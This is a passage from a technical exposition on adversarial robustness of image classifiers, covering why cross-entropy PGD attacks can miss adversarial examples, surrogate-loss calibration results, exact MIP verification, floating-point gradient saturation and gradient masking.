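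The second example has two input values and three classes, with logits $z_1=-x_2$, $z_2=-x_1$ and $z_3=x_1$. The input is (0, −1) and its true class is the first. The attacker may move the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8. A perturbation $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ changes the logits from (1, 0, 0) to $(1-\delta_2,\,-\delta_1,\,\delta_1)$.

The second class gains on the first in the direction (−1, 1), and the third gains in the direction (1, 1). At the unperturbed input both wrong classes have a probability of 0.212, so the gradient is

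$$0.212\times(-1,\,1) + 0.212\times(1,\,1) = (0,\;0.424)$$

The horizontal parts cancel, and the attack moves straight up to the edge of the ball at (0, 0.8). Moving diagonally towards either wrong class would have produced an error.

| Perturbation | Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.551 | First (correct) |
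| (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.379, 0.310, 0.310 | 0.970 | First (correct) |
| (0.566, 0.566) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.399, 0.147, 0.455 | 0.920 | Third (wrong) |

Robey and colleagues read the position of the maximum off a plot, and a short calculation confirms it. The loss is $\ln(1+2\cosh(\delta_1)\,e^{\delta_2-1})$, which rises with $\delta_2$, so the maximum is on the edge of the ball, where $\delta_1^2 = 0.64-\delta_2^2$. Maximising the loss means maximising $\ln\cosh\delta_1+\delta_2$. Because $\ln\cosh u$ is at most $u^2/2$, this quantity is at most $(0.64-\delta_2^2)/2+\delta_2$. This bound rises with $\delta_2$ and equals 0.8 at the largest allowed value, $\delta_2=0.8$. The point (0, 0.8) attains the bound, so it is the maximum. The loss has no other peak in the ball, so gradient ascent with small enough steps ends at this point wherever it starts.

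Varying the radius of the ball shows how much the attack overstates the robustness of this input.

| Radius | Highest cross-entropy | Prediction at that point | Adversarial example in the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.690 | Correct | No |
| 0.5 | 0.794 | Correct | No |
| 0.8 | 0.970 | Correct | Yes |
| 1.1 | 1.168 | Wrong | Yes |

The third class overtakes the first when $\delta_1+\delta_2$ exceeds 1, which is possible once the radius is above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. However, the exact cross-entropy attack finds no error until the radius exceeds 1. Using it to estimate the input margin would give a value 41% too high.

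### How far an exact attack can fall short

The size of the fault has a limit that depends only on the number of classes. To derive it, write the cross-entropy in terms of the differences between the logits:

$$L=\ln\left(1+e^{S}\right),\qquad S=\ln\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j-z_y}$$

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call S the soft logit margin loss in *MMA Training*. Their method trains a network to increase the input margin of each training image, and it uses S as a smooth replacement for the ordinary logit margin. They found the ordinary margin unstable in training because its gradient involves only the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and jumps whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring.

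L rises whenever S rises, so the same perturbation maximises both. Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of L is the gradient of S multiplied by $1-p_y$, so the two point in the same direction. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so in exact arithmetic it takes the same steps on either loss.

Let m be the logit margin, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. The largest term in the sum is $e^{-m}$, and the whole sum is at least this large and at most K − 1 times as large. Taking logarithms gives a bound that Ding and colleagues also state:

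$$-m\;\le\;S\;\le\;-m+\ln(K-1)$$

With two classes, the sum has only one term, so S equals −m. Raising the cross-entropy is then the same as lowering the logit margin, and an exact attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

For more classes, let $\delta_{CE}$ be the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy and $\delta_m$ the one with the lowest logit margin. Applying the right-hand inequality at $\delta_{CE}$, then the fact that $\delta_{CE}$ maximises S, and then the left-hand inequality at $\delta_m$ gives

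$$m(\delta_{CE})\;\le\;\ln(K-1)-S(\delta_{CE})\;\le\;\ln(K-1)-S(\delta_m)\;\le\;\ln(K-1)+m(\delta_m)$$

The logit margin at the cross-entropy optimum is therefore at most ln(K − 1) above the lowest margin in the ball. If the lowest margin is below −ln(K − 1), the margin at the cross-entropy optimum is also negative and the attack succeeds. An exact attack can miss a misclassification in the ball only when the lowest margin is between −ln(K − 1) and 0.

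For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the limit is ln 9, or 2.20, so the attack can miss an adversarial example only if the leading wrong class is at most nine times as probable as the true class. The limit is 4.60 with 100 classes and 6.91 with 1,000.

An attack can come close to this limit. Suppose that one image in the ball gives the true class a probability of 0.101 and divides the rest equally among the nine other classes, which then have just under 0.100 each. Another image gives the true class 0.102 and a single wrong class almost all of the remaining 0.898. The losses are 2.293 and 2.283, so the attack returns the first image, which is classified correctly, instead of the second, which is misclassified with nearly 90% confidence. In the linear example, the lowest reachable margin was −0.13 and the attack stopped at 0.20, a gap of 0.33 compared with the limit of 0.69 for three classes.

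The highest loss in the ball also indicates whether an exact attack could miss an adversarial example. With K classes, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most ln K. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2. If the highest loss is below ln 2, the ball therefore contains no adversarial example, and if it is above ln K, the attack has found one. An exact attack can return a correctly classified image while missing an adversarial example only if the highest loss is between ln 2 and ln K, which is 0.693 to 2.303 for ten classes. In the linear example, this range is 0.693 to 1.099 and corresponds to radii between 0.307 and 1.

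The lower end of the range also gives a cautious estimate of robustness. The loss is ln 2 where the true class has a probability of one half, and Ding and colleagues note that the distance to the nearest such point never exceeds the input margin. In the linear example, this distance is 0.307, less than half the input margin of 0.707.

Multiplying all the logits by a factor s does not move the decision boundary, but it multiplies the logit margin by s while ln(K − 1) stays the same. In the original units, the gap shrinks to ln(K − 1)/s. In the linear example, doubling the logits is enough to move the point with the highest cross-entropy from (0, 0.8) to about (0.476, 0.643), where the classifier predicts the third class. The loss there is 0.899, compared with 0.850 at (0, 0.8). Two classifiers that agree on the label of every input can therefore differ in whether an exact cross-entropy attack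 succeeds. Larger logits can also make the gradient too small for a computer to represent, so they are not a complete remedy.

### What is left of the trainer's guarantee

Robey and colleagues write that using a surrogate in this way "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. Their argument is sound for the attack, as the linear example proves, but the claim is too strong for training.

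Their inequality compares the highest cross-entropy in the ball with the error at the point the attack returns. It also holds for the error at every other point in the ball, because no other point has a higher cross-entropy. The training loss therefore cannot be low if the ball contains an adversarial example, even one that the attack misses. In the linear example, the training loss is 0.970, from the correctly classified point, which is higher than the 0.920 at the misclassified one. If the highest loss is below ln 2, the ball contains no adversarial example, whichever point the attack returned.

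This guarantee has two weaknesses. First, it is weak until the loss is low. An average worst-case cross-entropy of 0.5 means only that at most 72% of inputs are vulnerable, and an average above 0.693 sets no limit at all. At such losses, training can lower the average without removing any errors, or even while adding some. Second, the guarantee requires the true maximum cross-entropy, which a gradient attack may not find.

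In a test, the mismatch makes the measured robust accuracy too high if the tester counts errors only at the points with the highest cross-entropy. An image that is classified correctly at that point but misclassified at another allowed point counts as robust, even when the search is perfect. A tester who could find the exact maximum could instead count the images whose highest loss is below ln 2, which would give a lower bound on robust accuracy. PGD can't give this bound because it may not find the maximum, which is also why the trainer's guarantee isn't available in practice.

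Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the largest wrong logit minus the true logit. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising the error indicator. If the maximum is positive, the attack has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. Their attack, BETA, searches for this maximum separately for each wrong class. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy at the point the attack returns.

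With two classes, this change makes no difference, because the same perturbation maximises both losses. Theorists have still found a problem in the two-class case, which must come from the trainer's loss.

### Which losses lead to the fewest errors

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches its lowest reachable value also has an error rate that approaches its own lowest reachable value. Consistency is a stronger requirement than an upper bound, which is informative only when the loss is near zero. Calibration is the corresponding property at a single input and is usually easier to check.

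Without an attacker, the common losses pass this test. A convex loss on the score of a two-class classifier is calibrated exactly when its slope at a score of zero is negative. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, meets this condition.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers when there is an attacker. Suppose an input is equally likely to have the label +1 or −1, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.5. The linear classifier has a weight vector of length one, so the size of its score is the input's distance from the boundary. If the boundary passes through the input, the attacker can cause an error whichever label the input has. If the boundary is at a distance of 1, the attacker cannot move the input across it, and the classifier is wrong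 for only one of the two labels. The table compares these two positions.

| | Boundary through the input | Boundary at a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under attack | 100% | 50% |
| Average worst-case cross-entropy | 0.974 | 1.088 |
| Average shifted sigmoid loss | 0.622 | 0.598 |

The cross-entropy is lower in the position with twice as many errors, whatever numbers are chosen. When both labels are equally likely, the average loss at score a is (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2. If φ is convex, this average is convex and symmetric in a, so a = 0 minimises it. This is harmless in ordinary classification, because half of the labels will be wrong wherever the boundary lies. Under attack, however, the best classifier keeps the boundary away from such an input.

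The last row of the table uses a non-convex loss, $1/(1+e^{a-0.5})$ with a = y × score. It never exceeds 1, however wrong the prediction is, so moving the boundary away adds little to the loss on the label that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Bao and colleagues give exact conditions under which such bounded losses are calibrated for linear classifiers. A sigmoid shifted by any positive amount meets them, but an unshifted one does not. In one of their simulated datasets, a shifted ramp loss (a straight slope between two flat ends) left 1.2% of the points within the attacker's reach of the boundary, compared with 10.4% for a shifted hinge loss, which is convex. However, the hinge-loss classifier made fewer errors on unperturbed points.

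The loss in adversarial training is the maximum of a convex loss over a ball. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to losses of this kind, for neural networks with one hidden layer and some other models. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that the result also holds under a weaker definition of calibration. For plain convex losses, that paper rules out calibration even when the classifier can be any measurable function.

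Robey and colleagues also credit the negative result for linear models to *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier and colleagues, 2022). They suggest analysing their own method with Frank and Niles-Weed's 2023 consistency results for two-class losses.

How much this matters for image classifiers depends partly on how ambiguous the labels are. The proof uses an input with evenly divided labels, and few benchmark photographs have labels like that. Bao and colleagues add, in a corrected version of their paper, that convex losses can be calibrated if the probability of every input's more likely label exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount. But Awasthi and colleagues report simulations in which uncalibrated losses lead to poor classifiers even though an error-free classifier exists. They suggest that the choice of loss may help explain why robust accuracy is so much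 lower than clean accuracy. This is a conjecture, because their theorems concern two classes and much simpler models than the networks used on CIFAR-10.

Calibration does not imply consistency. Bao and colleagues originally stated that it does, but the corrected version of their paper withdraws the claim. Awasthi and colleagues disproved it by showing that no continuous loss of the kinds considered here is consistent for linear classifiers on every distribution. They label points on a disc with a linear rule, then flip some of the labels with probabilities that vary across the disc. They choose these probabilities so that the original rule remains the best one under attack, while every continuous surrogate leads to a rule far from it. They also prove that a ramp loss is consistent for several simple classes of model, under further conditions, if some classifier in the class reaches the lowest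 possible value of the loss.

### The lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach

Ambiguous labels are not the only source of the trainer's problem. It can also arise when every label is certain but the ε-balls of two images overlap. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, give a formula for the lowest worst-case cross-entropy that any classifier can reach, whatever its architecture. Earlier work had such bounds for the error rate only. For n training images, it reads

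$$\min_{\psi}\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\psi_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in A}\psi_i\le 1$$

for every group A of images with different labels whose ε-balls have a point in common. Here $\psi_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class of image i throughout its ball. The constraint follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. At a point shared by the balls of a cat and a dog, the classifier cannot give both classes more than one half.

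For a dataset of one cat and one dog with overlapping balls, the formula gives $\psi=1/2$ for both images and a lowest average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The lowest error rate is 50%, since a classifier can label every point in one image's ball correctly if it mislabels the overlap for the other. We can compare two classifiers on this dataset that are almost certain of the right answer everywhere outside the overlap.

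| | Indecisive classifier | Decisive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat in the overlap | Between 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Worst-case loss on the cat | 0.713 | 0.105 |
| Worst-case loss on the dog | 0.713 | 2.303 |
| Average worst-case loss | 0.713 | 1.204 |
| Images with an adversarial example | Both | The dog only |

The indecisive classifier is within 0.02 of the lowest possible loss but makes twice as many errors as necessary. If its probabilities in the overlap move closer to one half, with some still above and some below, the loss gets arbitrarily close to the minimum of 0.693, but an attack can still cause either image to be misclassified. So even when the labels are certain, the model is unrestricted and the attack is exact, a nearly minimal worst-case cross-entropy does not imply a nearly minimal error rate.

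If no two balls with different labels overlap, every $\psi_i$ can equal 1 and the lower bound is zero. If the model is also flexible enough to bring the loss close to zero, the error rate must approach zero too, so the trainer's guarantee works as intended. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, two balls overlap only if the images differ by at most 16/255 in each of their 3,072 colour values. Photographs of different objects will rarely match that closely, so overlap is unlikely to explain much of the error on the training images. However, a bound for those images does not carry over to the whole distribution they come from.

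Minimising cross-entropy also gives different probabilities from minimising errors. Suppose that one cat's ball overlaps those of two dogs. If a classifier draws its label at random from its probabilities, its expected error is lowest when it gives the cat zero probability in the overlaps. Cross-entropy on the cat would then be infinite. The average cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.637, when the classifier gives 1/3 to cat and 2/3 to dog in each overlap. If the classifier chooses the more probable label instead of drawing at random, both solutions protect the dogs but not the cat.

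For a finite set of images, the formula is a convex problem that standard optimisers can solve. The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes, but García Trillos and García Trillos point out that leaving out those for large groups still gives a valid, if looser, lower bound. A trainer can compare either bound with a network's loss under attack on the same images. If the bound includes every constraint, the network's true distance from the optimum is at least the difference between the two, because PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss. But if some constraints are left out, the true distance may be smaller than that difference, because the bound may lie below the optimum.

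## When gradient ascent fails to find the highest loss

Even when cross-entropy is the right objective, PGD can stop at a perturbation whose loss is well below the highest in the ε-ball. With two classes, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy also has the lowest logit margin, so if an attack on cross-entropy misses an adversarial example in the ball, the fault lies in the search, not the objective. Some of these search failures come from the shape of the loss and others from computer arithmetic.

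### Several peaks in one ball

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the problem. A ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in image classifiers, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the network has one input value, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and two logits:

$$z_1 = 1+1.5\,\delta,\qquad z_2 = -0.2+\max(0,\,2\delta+0.2)-\max(0,\,2\delta-0.4)$$

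The first class is the true one, and its logit falls steadily as δ falls. The wrong class's logit rises at a rate of 2 as δ increases from −0.1 to 0.2 and is constant elsewhere.

| δ | True logit | Wrong logit | Logit margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.854 |
| −0.1 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 1.05 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.341 |
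| 1 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 0.116 |

At δ = 0 the wrong logit rises faster than the true one, so gradient ascent increases δ until it reaches the small peak at 0.2. The highest loss is at δ = −1, where the network misclassifies the input. PGD with small steps reaches it only from starting points below −0.1, which make up 45% of the ball. FGSM takes its full-size step from 0 to 1, where the loss is lower than at the start.

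The number and size of the steps matter even from a good starting point. From −0.15, ten steps of 0.05 take the attack to −0.65, but the network makes no mistake until δ is below −0.8. Steps of 0.5 from δ = 0 alternate between 0 and 0.5 and never reach the peak at 0.2. But long steps can also carry the attack over a dip in the loss, so some attacks begin with long steps and then shorten them. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, start with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and reduce them linearly to zero over 100 steps.

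The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 91.8% of the test images against a single 100-step run of the attack, compared with 93.2% against a single 40-step run.

### Why no fast method can guarantee the maximum

Finding the highest loss of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, such as optimal scheduling, for which nobody has found one. A short proof works by encoding one of these problems, 3-SAT, in a network.

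A 3-SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", each with three different variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let the ε-ball cover this whole range. For each clause c, let $s_c$ be the sum of its three parts, counting $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1-x_i$ for a negated one. Then build a two-class network with the logit margin

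$$m(x) = -\tfrac12+\sum_i\min(x_i,\,1-x_i)+\sum_c\max(0,\,1-s_c)$$

ReLUs can compute every term. If some assignment makes all the clauses true, then at that assignment both sums are zero, the margin is −½ and the network misclassifies the input.

Suppose instead that no assignment satisfies every clause. If every $x_i$ in an input is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, at least one clause is false, so $s_c$ is 0 for that clause. Undoing the rounding raises $s_c$ by at most the total rounding distance of the clause's three variables, and the first sum adds at least that distance to the margin. The two sums therefore always add up to at least 1, and the margin is at least ½ everywhere in the ball.

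The highest cross-entropy is thus 0.974 if the clauses can all be satisfied and at most 0.474 if they can't, so a search guaranteed to come within 0.49 of the maximum would solve 3-SAT. This holds for any radius ε, since larger first-layer weights can compensate for a smaller ε. However, the result only shows that some networks are this hard to search, and trained networks may be easier.

### What exact solvers found

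For small networks, an exact search is possible. A mixed-integer solver treats each ReLU as a switch with two positions. If v is the ReLU's input, known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, and r is its output, the solver adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge v,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le v-l(1-a)$$

Setting a = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces r to equal v. Once every switch is fixed, the problem is linear and easy to solve. With n switches there are up to $2^n$ combinations, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

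Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made this method practical for networks with thousands of ReLUs. They first compute bounds on each ReLU's input, because a ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the ball needs no switch. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 per image needed a switch at ε = 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. For every image, it either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. The table compares the resulting exact error rate with the errors that PGD found. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. "Certified" training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, instead of the estimate that PGD gives.

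| MNIST network | ε | Clean error | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

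PGD overstated robust accuracy on these networks by less than one percentage point at an ε of 0.1, about three points at 0.3 (the usual ε for MNIST), and almost ten at 0.4. The comparison counts misclassifications rather than loss values, and there are ten classes, so it can't show whether the search failed or the objective was badly chosen.

PGD rarely failed when an image's nearest adversarial example was close by, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues' explanation is that when the nearest adversarial example is only just within ε, few starting points are likely to lead gradient ascent to an adversarial example. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just within ε, so that it appears robust to PGD.

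These results don't carry over directly to the large networks that researchers usually train with PGD. A PGD-trained network the same size as the convolutional one had 546 undecided ReLUs per image instead of 121. The solver took 136 seconds per image and reached its 20-minute limit on so many images that it could only place the true error between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD found an error of 4.10%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, PGD found an error rate of 76.52% for a certified residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, and the true rate was between 77.29% and 77.60%. But that network misclassified 73% of clean images, so few were left on which PGD could fail.

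Faster methods prove a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, whereas PGD gives an upper bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that PGD's upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds on ten MNIST images, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. This gap is poor evidence against PGD, because loose lower bounds could account for much of it. On the small networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly, the best lower bound of this kind under the ℓ∞ norm was less than half the true distance.

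### What agreement between restarts can prove

Mądry and colleagues ran gradient ascent from 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, and the runs on each image ended at similar losses. If gradient ascent reaches some higher peak from a fraction q of the starting points in the ball, the probability that n random starts all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. After 100,000 misses, we can be 95% confident that q is below about 3 in 100,000, so an attacker who relies on random restarts would rarely find such a peak.

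A higher peak could exist even if random restarts of PGD never reach it. In 3,072 dimensions, a region can be very small without being unusual. If PGD reached a peak only when ten particular colour values all started in the lowest tenth of their ranges, the starting points that led to it would fill one ten-billionth of the ball, and 100,000 restarts would have a 99.999% chance of missing it. An attacker who used a different loss or a better starting point might still find it on the first attempt.

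### Saturation and the scale of the logits

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x(z_j-z_y),\qquad 1-p_y=\frac{1}{1+e^m}$$

where j is the wrong class and m is the logit margin. At a margin of 10, the factor $1-p_y$ is 0.000045. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient entries. But a computer stores numbers with limited precision, and when the network is very confident, parts of the gradient become exactly zero.

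The computed gradient falls to zero in two stages as the margin m grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so $1+e^{-m}$ rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The computed $p_y$ is then 1, and the true class's contribution, $-(1-p_y)\nabla_x z_y$, disappears. The wrong class's contribution, $p_j\nabla_x z_j$, remains because floating-point formats can store a very small number much more accurately than its difference from 1. It becomes zero only when $e^{-m}$ is smaller than any positive number the format can hold. Yu and Xu put this limit at a margin of 103.28 for 32-bit arithmetic, 16.64 for 16-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit.

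| Logit margin | Exact value of $1-p_y$ | What is left of the gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.289 | Both contributions |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Both contributions |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | The wrong class's only |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | Nothing |

Losing one contribution can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose that raising a pixel value lowers the true logit at a rate of 0.008 and the wrong logit at a rate of 0.003. Raising the value narrows the margin between them, so the attack should raise it. But if only the wrong class's contribution is left, the pixel's gradient entry is negative and the attack lowers the value. When both contributions are zero, the sign is zero too, and PGD stays at its random starting point. Every restart then ends with a loss close to zero, so the final losses agree almost perfectly even though PGD has not increased any of them.

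Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can stop a PGD attack on cross-entropy. In a two-class network, multiplying by 120 raises an image's margin from 0.9 to 108. The same adversarial examples still exist within the allowed perturbation, but an attack in 32-bit arithmetic can't find them because the gradient rounds to zero. Yu and Xu showed this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. At each attack step, they rescaled the logits so that the two largest differed by a fixed amount T. Once T was large enough for the gradient to round to zero, the measured robust accuracy rose to the level of clean accuracy.

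Long training tends to produce large logits even without any rescaling, because once a network classifies its training images correctly, larger logits lower the cross-entropy further. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, saw this in networks trained for many epochs past their best test loss. Far from the decision boundary, the input gradients were often vanishingly small, and the computer returned many as zero. FGSM became much less effective there, and Burfitt et al. recommend using a different attack.

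### Losses that do not depend on the scale

One remedy is to remove the softmax. The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner is the logit margin with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y$$

The gradient of a logit-difference loss has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the loss and its gradient by the same constant, so the sign step stays the same. However, the change in the loss value can affect an attack that compares it with a fixed threshold.

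Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, remove this dependence too. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph with logits 2.0, 1.1 and −1.0, the DLR loss is −0.9/3.0 = −0.3. Multiplying every logit by ten gives −9/30, which is still −0.3. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong.

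A version for attacks that aim at a particular class t is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\left(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

The original denominator would not work here because the numerator would equal it whenever the true class had the largest logit and the target the third-largest. The loss would then stay at −1 however the attack changed the input.

Croce and Hein intend the denominator to favour points where the two largest logits are close together and the third is lower. The denominator can also make the loss rise when the input is no closer to being misclassified. If the ship logit in the cat example falls from −1 to −2, the DLR loss rises from −0.3 to −0.225, although the margin is still 0.9.

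Yu and Xu ran the same 100-step attack with several losses on many published networks. Their own loss, MIFPE, is the cross-entropy of logits rescaled at each step so that the two largest differ by about 1. The table gives robust accuracy for five of these networks. The last column gives the lowest value listed for each network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Those values come from ensembles of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

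| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Neural level sets, MNIST | 99.35 | 99.28 | 94.68 | 95.09 | 94.67 | 90.85 |
| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 85.14 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
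| Robustness library, CIFAR-10 | 87.03 | 51.56 | 52.07 | 52.81 | 49.84 | 49.25 |

Saturation explains the first row. In the CIFAR-10 network trained with neural level sets, the two largest logits differed by thousands for many images, which is too large a gap even for 64-bit arithmetic. The attack on cross-entropy could therefore hardly change the input, and it overstated robust accuracy by 39 points. Using the margin loss instead removed nearly all of this overestimate.

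The hypersphere network has the opposite problem. Its two largest logits differ by less than 1, which is far too little to saturate the softmax. With such small logits, the softmax gives all the wrong classes similar weights, and their directions can cancel in the gradient, as in the three-class linear example. Very large or very small logits can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

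Yu and Xu attribute the remaining differences mainly to rounding errors in the gradient, which they found to be smallest when T is about 1. One of their own experiments makes this doubtful. Below the limits for saturation, the attack's success depended on T in much the same way in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, although rounding errors are trillions of times smaller in 64-bit than in 16-bit. A more likely explanation is that T changes the weights of the wrong classes. As the margin shrinks, MIFPE multiplies the logits by a larger number, so the leading wrong class gets almost all of the weight. Near the boundary, the attack therefore behaves like one on the margin loss, while further away it still depends on several classes.

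Removing the dependence on scale does not always make an attack stronger. On the Robustness library's network, the margin loss and DLR both found fewer errors than cross-entropy. DLR also found fewer errors than the margin loss on all 19 CIFAR-10 networks tested with ε close to 8/255.

### Gradient masking

Saturation is one form of gradient masking, because it stalls an attack without removing any adversarial examples. A defence can also cause gradient masking by rounding the input. If a classifier first rounds every colour value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels, its output is constant between the rounding thresholds, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. Yet a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale can push nearly every value across a threshold. An attacker can get a useful direction by applying the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the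 backward pass.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave the standard account of the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They distinguish three cases: the defence makes gradients non-existent or incorrect, the defence is random and so its gradients are too, or a very deep computation makes gradients vanish or explode. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on these effects. Their attacks, adapted to these defences, defeated six completely and one partly.

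A change to the training loss can also cause masking, even when nothing in the network suggests it. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both seemed to give robustness with little extra computation, because neither needs an attack during training. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that the two methods mainly made the loss harder for PGD to maximise, and that stronger searches still found adversarial examples. Adversarial logit pairing, a related method that does train on attacked images, gave some real robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed. PGD results depended heavily on the attack's settings.

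The margin loss can also fail, as the two-ReLU network shows. At δ = 0, the wrong logit has a slope of 2 and the true logit has a slope of 1.5, so the margin loss has a slope of 0.5 and the attack moves right. But the wrong logit stops rising at 0.2, whereas moving left would have lowered the true logit all the way to the left end. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call this pattern imbalanced gradients, in a paper of the same name, and propose attacking one of the two logits alone for some steps before attacking the full margin. In the example, lowering only the true logit takes the attack from 0 to the misclassification at −1.

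### How a missed maximum misleads the trainer

An attack that stops too early also affects the weights, because the trainer computes their gradient at the perturbation that the attack returns. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can give a misleading update, and notes that trainers usually stop the search early anyway. In the two-ReLU network, the update moves a weight in the wrong direction. Let w be the weight that multiplies δ in the true logit, currently 1.5. Raising w lowers the loss at δ = 0.2, so the trainer raises it, but this increases the loss at the true maximum, δ = −1.

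| | w = 1.5 | w = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the point PGD finds from δ = 0 | 0.341 | 0.335 |
| Highest loss in the ball | 0.854 | 0.913 |

Training appears to improve the model while the worst-case loss rises. In this example, that stops once w exceeds 2, because the slope at δ = 0 changes sign and PGD moves left to the misclassification. Such a correction isn't guaranteed in a larger network.

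### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Even a perfect attack leaves a question about the update, which ignores the perturbation's dependence on the weights. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the ball at weights θ, and Δ* for the set of all perturbations that reach it. If the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with the weights and the perturbation, then φ changes in a direction h at the rate

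$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*}\;h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

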